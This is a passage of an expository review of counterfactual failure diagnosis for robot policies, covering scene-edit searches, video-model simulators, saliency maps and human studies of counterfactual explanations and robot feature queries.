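An edit that lets the agent succeed doesn't show whether the edited concept is task-relevant. Suppose the agent collides with a distractor that blocks its way, but reaches the goal once the distractor is removed. The distractor caused the failure, but it is still task-relevant, and training the policy to ignore it would produce more collisions.

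The formula can fail in this case because the user's demonstration goes around the obstacle, whereas the policy in the emptied scene goes straight to the goal. Unless the detour is smaller than the tolerance, the two runs don't match, and the search rejects the edit that identified the cause.

The formula compares the policy's actions in the edited scene with *a*\*(*s*, *R*′), the actions the user wants in the original scene. If the edited concept is irrelevant, the user wants the same actions in both scenes, so a match means the policy did the right thing in the edited scene. If the concept is relevant, the policy can match those actions and still do the wrong thing in the edited scene. For example, when the owner wants only the glass mug, the policy's run with a ceramic mug matches the demonstration, so material caused the failure, but this owner would not have wanted the robot to fetch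 the ceramic mug.

### Joint causes

Real scenes often differ from the training scenes in several ways at once. Suppose the mug is glass and a cat has walked in, but the training scenes had no glass mugs or cats. One policy might fail only when both changes are present, while another might fail whenever either is.

| Scene | Policy A: fails only if both are present | Policy B: fails if either is present |
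|---|---|---|
| Glass mug, cat (the failed scene) | fails | fails |
| Ceramic mug, cat | succeeds | fails |
| Glass mug, no cat | succeeds | fails |
| Ceramic mug, no cat | succeeds | succeeds |

For policy A, changing the mug and removing the cat are equally small edits, and either one repairs the run. The formula has no rule for choosing between them. The original mug and the cat are each a cause in the sense that the failure would not have happened without it. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the answer may not be unique and leave it to the user to check the inferred concept. A program should report every edit of the minimal size, because reporting only the first one it finds would hide the tie.

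With policy B, no single edit fixes the failure. If the search stops there, the cause seems to be missing from the list, although both causes are on it. Finding them requires a much larger search over double edits. It would take fewer trials here to work in the other direction, adding the glass mug and the cat one at a time to a scene the policy can handle and seeing that each addition causes a failure.

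### Causes outside the list

Peng and colleagues assume that their list includes some of the concepts that affect behaviour but may omit others. They included such omissions in their experiments by moving the goal from the bottom right of the grid to the bottom left. No change of colour makes the policy go there, so the search finds nothing, and the correct response from the user is that the cause is not on the list.

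An empty result is informative, but recent benchmarks suggest it would be common. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) tested six policies on the altered tasks of *LIBERO-Plus*. Average success was 58.26 percent when the camera moved and 60.35 percent when the robot's own appearance or body changed, and five of the six models did worst under one of these two changes. Changes in lighting did much less harm. *RoboLab* (2026), another simulation benchmark, reports success of 90 to 100 percent under changed shadows, colour temperature and brightness. The object's position mattered more. Success was most likely when the object was about half a metre from the robot's base, probably because of the arm's reach.

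A list of colours, shapes and materials contains none of these causes. Camera position and object position could be added, but they vary continuously and would have to be searched on a grid. Changing them also usually changes the actions the task requires, so a run in the edited scene can't be compared step by step with the original demonstration.

In *RoboMD*, Sagar, Duan and colleagues (2024) try to rely less on a hand-written list. They collect runs of a policy under known variations, label them as successes or failures, and train a network to place runs with similar outcomes close together in a 512-dimensional space. They then use reinforcement learning to train a second policy to move through this space towards failures. This training needs no further robot runs, because the outcome at each step comes from the nearest known run. They report finding up to 23 percent more distinct vulnerabilities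 than vision-language baselines did.

*RoboMD* can rank untested variations, such as a red cube when the known runs used other colours. But a person chose the initial variations, and the prediction for a new one depends on how closely it resembles them. A point in the space may also not correspond to any physically possible scene. The method is better suited to deciding what to test next than to explaining why a particular run failed.

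### Demonstrations and edits that mislead

Requiring actions to match at every step excludes many good runs. Suppose the user pauses while passing the table, so the demonstrated movements are 20, 0 and 20 centimetres. The policy with the ceramic mug moves 20, 19 and 1 centimetres and ends in the same place, but the largest gap is now 19 centimetres, so the search rejects the correct edit. Peng and colleagues note that one could instead compare whole trajectories, which can allow for differences in timing. That comparison would still reject a run in which the robot passed the table on the other side.

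*Realistic Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning-Controlled Mobile Robots using 2D LiDAR* (Remman and Lekkas, 2025) replaces the demonstration with a target range of actions. The policy steers a small wheeled robot using 180 laser distance readings. In one test, the robot was driving forwards at 0.96 of its top speed, and Remman and Lekkas asked what surroundings would make it stop or reverse while turning very little. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and mutates its best candidates, placed virtual circles and rectangles around the robot until the policy's action fell within the target range. With 100 generations of 100 candidates, the search needs at most about 10,000 evaluations. Each evaluation requires only one action from the policy, whereas DFA has to compare a whole run.

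In the same study, an existing method called DiCE altered the readings directly. The result looked like noise rather than a room, because DiCE did not account for neighbouring readings normally hitting the same object. Restricting the edits to shapes produced plausible obstacles. DFA restricts its edits to nameable concepts for a similar reason. Without that restriction, a search over pixels could find an invisible change that flips the policy's actions but gives the user no useful information.

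An edit meant to change one visual concept can change other parts of the image too. An image model that turns a glass mug into a ceramic one may also blur its outline, remove a reflection or shift the handle. If the policy then succeeds, any of these changes might be the reason. A sensible control is to have the same model redraw the mug as glass and check that the policy still fails.

### Concepts the policy wrongly ignores

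Diagnosis by editing cannot identify a concept when the policy fails because it ignores that concept, however good the editor is. For example, the policy that fetches the red object instead of the yellow one fails because its actions do not depend on colour, which means π(*s̃*) = π(*s*) for every change of colour. Its actions in *s* differ from the demonstration, so its actions in *s̃* differ in the same way, and no edit of colour can satisfy the condition.

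The search may still return a diagnosis. If removing the red object makes the policy go to the yellow one, the diagnosis is "the red object was present". This is true but can lead to the wrong repair. The user would call the red object irrelevant, and training with assorted extra objects may not teach the policy to choose by colour. Detecting the real fault requires the opposite test, a change that should alter the policy's actions, such as the colour swap described earlier.

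A concept can have a measurable effect inside a policy's network that is too weak to change where the robot's arm goes. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) examined robot policies that kept moving toward the original target after the instruction named another. Changing the instruction still altered the policies' intermediate action predictions, most strongly when the new instruction was a random sentence.

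### Planting the cause and measuring the damage

*What Matters, When?* (Chavan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reverses DFA's approach by starting with scenes the policy can handle and adding objects that compete with the right one. The policy is ACT (Action Chunking with Transformers), an imitation learner that predicts a short sequence of actions at a time, trained on 100 simulated demonstrations for each of two tasks. In the first task, the robot moves a randomly placed object to a container in a fixed position. In the second, the container's position also varies.

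The added objects and containers matched the right ones in colour, shape or neither. Chavan and colleagues recorded how often the robot picked the right object, how often it lifted that object after picking it, and how often it then placed it correctly. Unlike a single success rate, these conditional rates show the stage at which runs fail.

With no competitors in the scene, ACT succeeded in 98.5 percent of runs on the first task and 99.7 percent on the second. With three objects of the target's colour in the scene, the robot picked the correct object 39.2 percent of the time on the second task. When it did pick correctly, it still lifted the object 93.8 percent of the time, and it placed 95.5 percent of the objects it lifted. With two containers of the correct container's shape, picking stayed at 97.5 percent, but correct placement fell to 33.9 percent.

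A policy that chose at random among four objects of the same colour would pick correctly 25 percent of the time, and ACT did somewhat better. A policy that chose at random among three containers of the same shape would place correctly 33.3 percent of the time, which is almost exactly what ACT achieved. ACT's placing was about as accurate as if it had chosen containers by shape alone.

The high rates after a correct choice support Chavan and colleagues' conclusion that the policy kept its motor skill but applied it to the wrong thing. They also show that relevance can change during a run, since the object's appearance matters while the robot is picking it up and the container's matters once the robot is holding it. A single yes-or-no relevance judgement for the whole task does not capture this change.

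The diagnosis led to three repairs. One pastes images of competing objects into the demonstrations, a form of data augmentation. Another adds a penalty to the training loss,

λ<sub>+</sub>(1 − ⟨*A*, *M*<sub>phase</sub>⟩) + λ<sub>−</sub>⟨*A*, *M*<sub>distractor</sub>⟩,

where *A* is the attention of one part of the network, *M*<sub>phase</sub> marks the object or container that matters at that moment, and *M*<sub>distractor</sub> marks the competitors. The penalty is small when attention falls on the right thing. The remaining repair gives the policy a cropped picture of the target object or container, without its location, and a small predictor decides which of the two pictures to show. The version called ACT-Modified combines all three. Chavan and colleagues tested the policies with one competitor of every type present.

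| Policy | Simulation, fixed container | Simulation, varying container | Real arm, fixed container | Real arm, varying container |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ACT | 39.5 | 14.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Augmentation only | 100.0 | 64.0 | not tested | not tested |
| ACT-Modified | 94.5 | 88.5 | 65 | 60 |

*Success in percent, with 600 runs per figure in simulation and 20 on the real arm.*

Augmentation alone solved the task with the fixed container and did better there than the full combination. With a varying container it did not fully solve the task, and measurements inside the network suggest why. Chavan and colleagues compared the network's internal state during placing with and without competitors. The state shifted by a cosine distance of 0.199 in standard ACT, 0.0125 in ACT-Modified, and 0.0011 in the augmented policy. The competitors therefore affected the augmented policy least, yet after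 a correct pick and lift it placed correctly 66.3 percent of the time, compared with 100 percent for ACT-Modified.

The augmented policy partly lacked information about where the container was. On a measure of how clearly a policy's internal states separate containers on the left from those on the right, ACT-Modified scored 0.20, the augmented policy 0.09 and standard ACT 0.01. A policy that ignored the image would be perfectly invariant, so training for invariance can do harm if it also weakens the policy's response to things that matter. Chavan and colleagues say this remains a correlation, with only three policies to compare.

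They did test one link by intervention, in a separate trial with cups. When they replaced the picture of the target with a picture of a distractor, the share of runs in which the robot went for the distractor rose from at most 1 percent to between 35 and 91 percent. The picture contained no location, so its content must have redirected the arm.

A smaller study used π<sub>0.5</sub>, the VLA, on a procedure for handling medical instruments, where the state of the instrument determines the correct destination. Without the visual cue it was trained with, the policy succeeded in 20 of 25 trials, and all five failures occurred in the ten trials that required a choice of destination. With the cue, it succeeded in all 25. Five failures in ten trials is consistent with guessing between two destinations, but ten trials are too few to establish that the policy was guessing.

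Chavan and colleagues found that colour guides picking and shape guides placing, but they caution that this may hold only for the objects they used, because they did not fully balance colours and shapes. They also note that policies that receive a picture of the target have information that standard ACT lacks. In the instrument study, the compared versions did not receive equivalent guidance, and the researchers used a visible marker and a fixed rule in place of real contamination.

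### Why a saliency map is weaker evidence

A saliency map colours the parts of an image that most affect a network's output, and is much quicker to produce than a set of edited scenes. A program typically blurs or masks small patches and records how much the output changes, or computes the output's sensitivity to each pixel. Like scene editing, both methods intervene on the image, but on pixels rather than concepts.

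In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) examined 46 claims from 11 papers that used saliency maps to interpret game-playing agents. Forty proposed an explanation of the agent's behaviour, and only three came with any further experimental evidence. One claim was that an agent had noticed a diver but mistaken it for an enemy, and Atrey and colleagues point out that it is hard to say what observation would refute this.

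Atrey and colleagues then tested three such explanations by changing the state of the game. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. According to a well-known account, agents learn to dig a tunnel through the wall and aim the ball at it, and the saliency maps highlighted the tunnel. If the agent had learned to recognise tunnels, the highlighting should have followed the tunnel when the researchers moved it sideways with the bricks. It did not, and it depended heavily on where the tunnel was on the screen.

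In Amidar, a maze game, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's own figure. The researchers reset the score, randomised it, froze it, or made it count down. The agent earned less under these changes, often because it died early, so the saliency map had correctly highlighted a spurious cue that affected its behaviour. However, the score stayed about as salient under every manipulation, whether the agent's performance fell a little or a lot, and the correlations between the change in saliency and the change in reward were only 0.04 to 0.27. The third explanation, that enemies become more salient as they get closer, failed before any intervention because the recordings showed no meaningful relation between distance and saliency.

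Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for forming hypotheses but unreliable for confirming them. Their experiments cover two games and one type of agent, but the problem applies equally to a robot's camera. Blurring a patch produces an image unlike those the network was trained on and, like an attention mask, can't isolate the mug's material. Atrey and colleagues call an intervention "fat-hand" when it unintentionally alters other relevant things, which a careless scene edit can also do.

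A newer approach intervenes inside the network. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) split a policy's internal activity into many features, relate each one to the robot's position, movement and surroundings, and then turn features up or down to see how the actions change. They report that changes in these features help to detect and explain failures in simulation and on a real robot. Turning a feature up or down tests whether it affects the actions, but the feature's name still rests partly on what it was correlated with, so a feature labelled "glass" could respond to glare.

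### Scene editors since DFA

DFA's experiments took place in simulators, where an object's colour can be changed by editing a number. Peng and colleagues pointed to progress in image editing as a way to make such changes for real homes. That part of their assumption has held up fairly well. In *Predictive Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025) edited photographs from a real robot by giving an image model written instructions, such as to add a black bin at the edge of the mat and change nothing else. The model produced four versions of each edit, and a vision-language model chose the best or rejected them all.

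The researchers wanted to predict which changes would harm a policy without trying them on the robot. They covered twelve changes, including coloured lighting, coloured table surfaces, extra objects, a person standing nearby and a different table height. For each change, they edited 100 images from the start of a run and measured how far the policy's internal representation of each image lay from those of normal images. They set a distance threshold that about 35 percent of normal images exceeded, matching the policy's normal failure rate. The predicted success rate under a change was the share of edited images within that threshold.

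More than 500 runs on a real arm tested the predictions for two policies. The average error was 0.10 for one policy and 0.19 for the other, and the rank correlations between the predicted and actual rankings of the changes were 0.8 and 0.7. Some results would have been hard to guess. Raising or lowering the table by a few centimetres cut one policy's success rate from about 65% to about 10%, while a person close to the table made little difference.

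The method measures how unfamiliar the first image of the edited scene is, not what the policy would do there, and an unfamiliar image need not lead to wrong actions. Majumdar and colleagues checked this step separately by using real photographs of the changed scenes. The errors were 0.20 and 0.21, no better than with edited images. With only about 20 photographs per change, the comparison is noisy, but it gives no sign that unrealistic edits were the main source of error.

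The edits have known faults. Editing the lighting leaves the shadows where they were, and an object added separately to the overhead and wrist images may not have the same geometry in both. The edits also can't represent changes that a camera can't see, such as a heavier mug.

DFA needs the policy's actions over a whole run, but an edited photograph shows only the first moment. Once the robot moves, the policy needs new images. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) generate these with Veo 2, a Google DeepMind video model that they trained further on robot data. They first edit the overhead picture with an image model and generate matching views for the other three cameras. The policy then acts, and Veo 2 generates what the cameras would see as a result of each action.

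The researchers tested four kinds of change: a coloured cloth on the table, a small soft toy, a large soft toy, and an unfamiliar object for the robot to handle. They then recreated the edited scenes with real objects. For their best policy, the video model ranked the changes almost correctly. Both sizes of toy did the least harm, the cloth did more, and the unfamiliar object did the most. Predicted and real success rates had a correlation of 0.86, but this figure comes from a single policy and very few conditions, and the predicted rates were too low throughout. The videos also showed how the policy failed. When told to put a pink brush in a bowl, it reached for the more familiar banana.

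Predicting the average harm of a change is easier than predicting the outcome of a single run, but diagnosing a failure depends on single runs. The video model's runs lasted eight seconds, and people had to score them. In one run, an object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling something else. An error like that during a diagnosis could lead someone to blame the wrong concept or rule out the one responsible.

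Other tests of video models suggest the same caution. *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model* (Quevedo, Liang and Yang, 2025) found that its model preserved the ranking of policies but made familiar actions look worse than they were and unfamiliar actions look better. *DreamTrue* (2026), which proposes a rival model, reports that the existing model Ctrl-World showed success in 26 runs that had failed. The stated precision of 76.15 percent implies about 109 apparent successes in total. In DFA's search, a false success would look like a repair that works.

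*WorldFailBench* (2026) addresses diagnosis most directly, by comparing generated runs with reference runs on the type of failure, the stage at which it occurs and the response to changes in the scene. Models that predicted success rates well could still be wrong about which failures occurred and when, and generated runs often understated how much a change in the scene affected success. Understating the effect can hide a real cause, because the runs with the glass and ceramic mugs come out too similar. *StressDream* (2026) counters missed failures by steering the video model towards them wherever a failure is plausible. This helps reveal risks, but a model steered towards failure is unreliable for testing whether a particular edit would have prevented one.

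Changing the real scene is still the most reliable way to test a single suspected cause. Remman and Lekkas placed cardboard boxes where their algorithm had put virtual obstacles and ran the real robot again. The owner of the glass mug can similarly replace it with a ceramic one and repeat the request. Generated scenes are most useful before the search has narrowed to one cause, when trying all 432 possible edits by hand would be tedious.

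## Can people see which concept caused a failure?

After a successful search, the program can show the user the failed run alongside a run in an edited scene that went as the user wanted. The user still has to work out what went wrong. Peng and colleagues tested how well people do this with 20 participants at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, aged 18 to 35, of whom 10 percent had worked with machine learning.

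The participants worked through three simulated domains. In 2D Navigation, an agent moves to a coloured goal. In Minigrid, an agent picks up a key, unlocks a door and walks to a goal. In VIMA, a robot arm puts one object on another. Before each domain, the researchers explained the task, showed participants the list of concepts, and gave an example of each kind of shift.

| Kind of shift | Example | Correct diagnosis |
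|---|---|---|
| Changed object, irrelevant | The goal has a new colour, and the user wants the agent to go to any goal. | The object and the concept (the goal's colour) |
| Changed object, relevant | The goal has a new colour, and the user wants the yellow goal. | The object and the concept |
| New distractor, irrelevant | An extra object stands to one side. | All the distractor's listed concepts |
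| New distractor, relevant | An extra object blocks the way. | All the distractor's listed concepts |
| Other | The goal has moved to a different corner. | None of the listed concepts |

Each participant had 12 tasks. Each of the first two domains had one task with a changed object, one with a new distractor and one with an "other" shift, and VIMA had two of each. For each task, participants watched the failed run, named the concepts they thought had caused it, and said whether those concepts should matter. Then they saw a counterfactual demonstration and answered the same questions again. The 20 participants gave 240 responses in total.

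In all three domains, participants identified the right concept significantly more often with the counterfactual than with behaviour alone (p < .001). The gain was largest in VIMA, which has by far the most concepts to choose from. Peng and colleagues give the accuracies in a chart but not in the text.

Judging by the p-values, the gains appear to have been large. In 2D Navigation and Minigrid, 20 people with three tasks each would give 60 answers per condition. With that many answers, the chi-squared test that Peng and colleagues used gives p < .001 only if the two accuracies differ by at least about 30 percentage points when they average 50 percent, or about 24 points when they average 80 percent. The test assumes that all the answers are independent, but each person gave several.

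### What the design leaves open

Peng and colleagues call the study between-subject, meaning that different people take part in each condition, but they describe each participant answering first from behaviour alone and then again after seeing the counterfactual. This order could inflate the counterfactual's apparent benefit, because participants have spent more time with the failure by their second answer and may take the repeated question as a sign that their first was wrong. The order may also have hidden some of the benefit. Participants who had seen counterfactuals for earlier tasks knew more about what makes a policy fail, and could use this the next time they had only the failed run.

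A group that answered twice without seeing a counterfactual would have shown how much practice contributes. Practice alone seems unlikely to add 25 or 30 points, but it could account for some of the gain.

The counterfactuals were also better than those a user's own demonstrations would produce, because they came from an ideal demonstrator who did not pause or take detours. The study therefore measures how well people interpret correct counterfactuals, whereas at home they would sometimes get a wrong one or none.

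In four of the 12 tasks, the cause was not on the list, so no valid counterfactual existed. A participant who understood the procedure could answer "none" without studying the run. Answering this way is a legitimate use of the method, but it takes a different skill from recognising a cause.

In the other eight tasks, the failed scene and the edited scene differed only in what the participant had to name, so the task was close to a spot-the-difference puzzle. The program had made the edit, so it could have displayed a label such as "goal colour". Peng and colleagues want users to check the program's inference, and two runs give them something to check it against. But the study didn't test the label alone, so we don't know how much the second run adds to it.

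### Two groups with the same practice

In *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021) also questioned people before and after an explanation, but gave two groups different explanations. Participants had to find a flawed agent in Space Invaders, a video game in which the player steers a ship, shelters behind barriers and shoots at aliens. The flawed agent could not see its own ship because the researchers had masked that part of the screen. It scored almost as well as the normal agent, and people could not pick it out by watching.

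The 60 participants, who were not machine learning experts, played the game for five minutes and watched a video of each agent. They then said which agent was malfunctioning and whether it was blind to the aliens, bullets, ship or barriers. Next they studied 20 screenshots, each beside a changed version meant to make the agent act differently, with the differences highlighted. For half the participants, a generative network made the changed version, altering as little as possible. For the rest, a program searched 25 million real frames for the closest one in which the agent had acted differently. Participants noted which objects each agent seemed to attend to, saw a chart of their notes, and answered the original questions again.

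| | Generated picture, before | Generated picture, after | Real frame, before | Real frame, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found the flawed agent | 17 | 27 | 19 | 14 |
| Named what it could not see | 0 | 18 | 0 | 5 |

*Number of participants, out of 30 in each group.*

Both groups had the same practice and second chance, but only the group with generated pictures got better at finding the flawed agent. Both got better at naming the blind spot, though the group with real frames gave only 5 correct answers, compared with 18 for the other group. Since practice can't explain the difference between the groups, it is more likely that DFA's gain was also real. The fall from 19 to 14 could be chance (p = .14). Olson and colleagues also write that both kinds of picture significantly helped people find the flawed agent, but their figures for the real frames contradict this.

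Before they received the explanations, none of the 60 participants named the blind spot, although random guessing would have produced seven or eight correct answers. Perhaps they didn't suspect that the agent was blind to its ship because it steered the ship well.

Having few differences from the screenshot seems to have mattered more than looking realistic. People in a separate test rated the generated pictures as less realistic than real ones (4.00 against 4.97 on a six-point scale), but the real frames often differed from the screenshot in many ways at once. Some had an extra alien on the far side, and others came from a game that had just restarted.

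The flawed agent in this study ignored something important. As with the robot that ignored colour, no single edit can reveal this kind of fault, but a series of counterfactuals can hint at it. Participants could find the flaw because they saw ten pictures per agent, and the ship never moved in any of the flawed agent's pictures.

The pictures were less accurate than the participants' answers. *GANterfactual-RL* (2023) generated pictures with Olson and colleagues' method and fed them back to the same two agents, which took the intended action only 17 or 18 percent of the time, about the rate expected from choosing among the game's six actions at random. The pictures in Olson and colleagues' study may have been better than average, but people evidently can reach a correct diagnosis from pictures that don't reliably lead the agent to the intended action. DFA avoids this problem by running the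 policy in every edited scene.

The same paper tested a newer generator of counterfactual pictures on people, using three Pac-Man agents that had learned to value different objects. Participants had to name the object each one valued most. They averaged 0.8 out of 3 with no counterfactuals, 1.18 with Olson and colleagues' method and 1.65 with the new method. The new method's pictures led the agent to take the intended action about half the time.

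Part of this gain may come from who remained in the study. The researchers excluded people who never looked at a counterfactual, a rule that could only remove people from the groups that had them. All 30 people in the control group stayed in, compared with 23 of 30 in the best-scoring group. Participants with the new counterfactuals were also no more satisfied than the control group, and those with the older kind were significantly less satisfied, despite their higher average score. Users' own ratings are thus a poor measure of whether an explanation helped them.

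### When the cause is something the task does not need

In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025) randomly divided 70 people into two groups, which removes the problem of practice. Their agent had a world model, a network that predicts how the agent's actions will change the scene. They added a reverse world model, which works backwards from the result of the action the user wanted and generates the scene in which the agent would have chosen that action.

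The participants watched a robot try to make coffee in a simple two-dimensional game. The recipes were fictional, and some used lava, so knowing how to make real coffee didn't help. In each of four scenarios, the researchers had tampered with one object. Everyone saw a video and four snapshots of the run, and the 37 people in the explanation group also saw the scene the robot had expected beside each snapshot. Participants then chose one of four objects and one of four things that might have happened to it, so a random guess had a 1 in 16 chance of being right.

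| What the researchers did | Without explanation (33 people) | With explanation (37 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Moved an essential object | 33.3 | 86.5 |
| Removed an essential object | 42.4 | 83.8 |
| Obstructed an essential object | 27.3 | 62.2 |
| Removed a non-essential object | 3.0 | 27.0 |
| All scenarios | 26.5 | 64.9 |

*Correct answers in percent.*

The explanation significantly improved accuracy in every scenario and did not make people slower. They took 3.55 minutes per scenario with it and 3.68 without.

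The scenario with the non-essential object is the closest to a spurious cue, because the robot's behaviour depended on something it did not need for the coffee. Only one of the 33 people without an explanation found the cause, and guessing would have produced about two correct answers. Of the 37 people who were shown the expected scene, 27 still got it wrong. People may look for the cause among the things the task requires, and dismiss other things even when they can see that those have changed. Singh and colleagues asked participants to describe their reasoning but did not analyse the replies, so this explanation is still a guess.

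The researchers deliberately trained each agent in a single unchanging kitchen so that it would fail when something changed. The scene such an agent expects therefore looks much like that kitchen. The control group never saw the original kitchen, and an ordinary picture of it might have helped them as much as the reverse world model helped the other participants. For a robot trained in many kitchens, there would be no single original to show.

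### Cues that nobody suspects

Participants in DFA's study knew the possible causes in advance. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested what happens when people do not know them. They trained image classifiers on photographs, adding a small tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background only to those of one class. Some of the classifiers then relied on this cue.

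In one study, 200 people assessed a dog-breed classifier, and only one group was told that the classifier might rely on a spurious cue. Participants saw the predictions alone or with one of three explanations. These were SmoothGrad, a type of saliency map; TCAV, which scores how strongly a concept that a person has specified, such as stripes, affects a prediction; and an explanation based on influence functions, which shows the training images that most affected the prediction. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend the classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely).

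| | Normal classifier, not warned | Normal classifier, warned | Spurious classifier, not warned | Spurious classifier, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

*Median rating.*

Only people who had both a warning and TCAV rejected the spurious classifier. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the explanations was effective without a warning, though their table is slightly more encouraging. Without a warning, people who had SmoothGrad or TCAV rated the spurious classifier one point lower than the normal one, while people who had only predictions rated the two the same. But the lower rating was a median of 3, the middle of the scale, and a developer who got that answer would probably not look for a striped pattern.

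The rating also mixes whether people noticed the cue with whether they minded it. *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler et al., 2022) reports that people in its pilot studies called a model fit for use even when they knew it was biased.

Adebayo and colleagues compared each saliency map with an ideal one that highlights only the cue, on a scale where 1 means identical. For images of dogs with the tag, SmoothGrad scored 0.76 when the classifier relied on the tag and 0.73 when it did not. A viewer who saw the tag highlighted would therefore have learned almost nothing about whether the classifier used it. For images without the tag, most of the methods gave no clear sign that anything was wrong.

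None of these explanations was a counterfactual, so the results do not contradict DFA's. DFA users also have the advantage of starting with a failed run that contains the cause. But TCAV worked only for a cue that someone had thought to name, and DFA's search likewise tries only the concepts on its list. If the cause is not on the list, the user is in much the same position as the people who had no warning.

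Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that such explanations do contain evidence of unknown cues. They used a second classifier instead of a human viewer to judge from an explanation whether the model being explained relied on a cue. On images of simple shapes, this classifier was right 72 to 83 percent of the time with saliency maps, 80 to 89 percent with influential training images, and 71 to 74 percent with concepts. Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time.

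This classifier had learned from the explanations of 140 models, each labelled as relying on the cue or not, whereas a user has one model and no label. Cardozo and colleagues say that people often can't perceive the information. Their result suggests that software could screen explanations for warning signs, but it doesn't make the explanations easier for a person to read.

Sixt and colleagues tested counterfactuals directly, with less favourable results than DFA's. Their classifier distinguished two invented animals made of blocks, mainly by leg position but also by colour and, more weakly, block shape. The 240 participants judged which attributes affected its output. Some saw counterfactuals, others saw concepts that a program had extracted from the network, and others saw a plain grid of 50 images sorted by the classifier's output.

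The grid did better than the concepts and about as well as the counterfactuals, although counterfactuals helped people identify some attributes more accurately. Each counterfactual shifted an image towards the other class and could change legs, colour and shape together, so people did not see one difference at a time as they did in DFA. The grid is also a stronger baseline than the single failed run used in DFA's study. A fairer test of DFA would give the comparison group several ordinary runs, both successful and failed, and let them look for the pattern.

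### What a person needs to see

The studies favour showing people a failed run beside a successful one that differs in one visible way. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) similarly recommends that each counterfactual for an image classifier ideally change one concept, and that the set be varied enough to cover everything the model relies on. In *RACCER* (2023), people predicted an agent's behaviour better from counterfactual situations the agent could reach than from those of *GANterfactual-RL*, which ignores how one situation leads to another.

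The successful run has to be genuine. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports that people who received uninformative explanations became worse at predicting a classifier's decisions, and suggests that a wrong explanation is worse than none. A false success generated by a video model could likewise leave the owner mistaken about the cause and more confident than before.

Edits that did not help are also worth showing. The owner who blames the coffee table could watch the robot still miss the mug with the table gone, then succeed with a ceramic mug. The search already produces these failed runs, and they address the owner's existing belief. DFA's study showed participants only the successful edit, so the value of showing failed ones is untested.

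Pictures alone may not show people a cause that looks irrelevant. Most of Singh and colleagues' participants missed the non-essential object even with the expected scene beside the real one, so it seems wise to state the cause in words and highlight it in the image. Doing so will matter more in real homes. Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic (2026), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems*, note that researchers have mostly tried counterfactuals for learned agents in grid worlds and Atari games, where a changed object is easy to spot. In a cluttered kitchen, the owner might watch both runs without noticing that the mug is different.

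## How is a person asked whether a concept matters, and how good are the answers?

Once the search has traced the crash to the mug's material, the robot still has to find out whether its owner cares about material. *Designing Robot Learners that Ask Good Questions* (Cakmak and Thomaz, 2012) describes three kinds of question a robot can ask its teacher. In a label query, the robot performs a movement and asks whether it did the task correctly. In a demonstration query, it sets up a situation and asks the person to show it what to do. In a feature query, it asks about one aspect of the task in general terms, such as whether the way it grips an object matters.

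DFA's diagnosis step includes a label query and a demonstration query. Its relevance question is a feature query about the concept the search found.

People learning a task ask mostly feature queries. Cakmak and Thomaz showed 12 people two recorded demonstrations of each of four tasks and let them ask as many questions as they liked. The tasks were abstract versions of everyday ones, such as stacking coloured circles by rules borrowed from sandwich-making, so prior knowledge was little help. Participants asked about 41 questions each, of which 82 percent were feature queries, 14 percent label queries and 4 percent demonstration queries. But the feature category was broad and included four forms of question.

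| Form | Applied to the mug | Share of feature queries (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance test | Does the material matter? | 28 |
| Invariance test | Does it have to be ceramic? | 35 |
| Value test | Can it be glass? | 27 |
| Value request | What can it be made of? | 10 |

These forms of question differ in how much an answer narrows down what the owner will accept. Suppose mugs come in ceramic, metal and glass, and the owner accepts at least one of them. There are then seven possible sets of acceptable materials. An answer that material doesn't matter leaves one set, while an answer that it does leaves six. Asking "Can it be glass?" leaves four sets after a yes and three after a no. The open question identifies the exact set in one answer, provided the owner thinks of all the materials.

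In DFA, a user answers yes or no to whether a concept matters. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that this answer cannot convey a finer preference the user may have, such as accepting blue and green objects but not red ones.

### Quick answers with unspoken conditions

In a second experiment, Cakmak and Thomaz had 18 people teach a humanoid robot to pour cereal, add salt to a salad and pour a soft drink. The robot asked two scripted questions about each skill. Its feature queries were about the drink, such as whether the robot could pour it from different heights. Thirteen of the 18 participants thought the feature queries were the smartest, and ten thought the label queries were the easiest to answer, although the differences in ease were not significant.

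Participants took an average of 3.3 seconds to answer a label query, 7.2 seconds to answer a feature query and 24.1 seconds to respond to a demonstration query. The average for feature queries fell to 4.1 seconds after excluding cases where the experimenter had to repeat the question. Each type of query was always paired with the same skill, so some of these differences may be due to the skills.

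Fifteen of the 18 participants answered the feature queries with a plain yes or no. One of the others explained that the question about pouring heights had no yes-or-no answer because "it depended". Some people did not mention their reservations because they did not trust the robot to understand. One wrote on the questionnaire that their yes to a label query held only for a full box of cereal. The study measured how long people took and what they thought of the questions, but not whether their answers were accurate.

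When people asked questions themselves, about 59 percent of their feature queries came with a gesture or an action, such as gripping a block in several ways while asking whether the grip mattered. This showed the teacher the range of values the question covered, which is hard to describe in words for a grip or an angle. Cakmak and Thomaz recommend that robots do the same.

### Asking for the reason behind a preference

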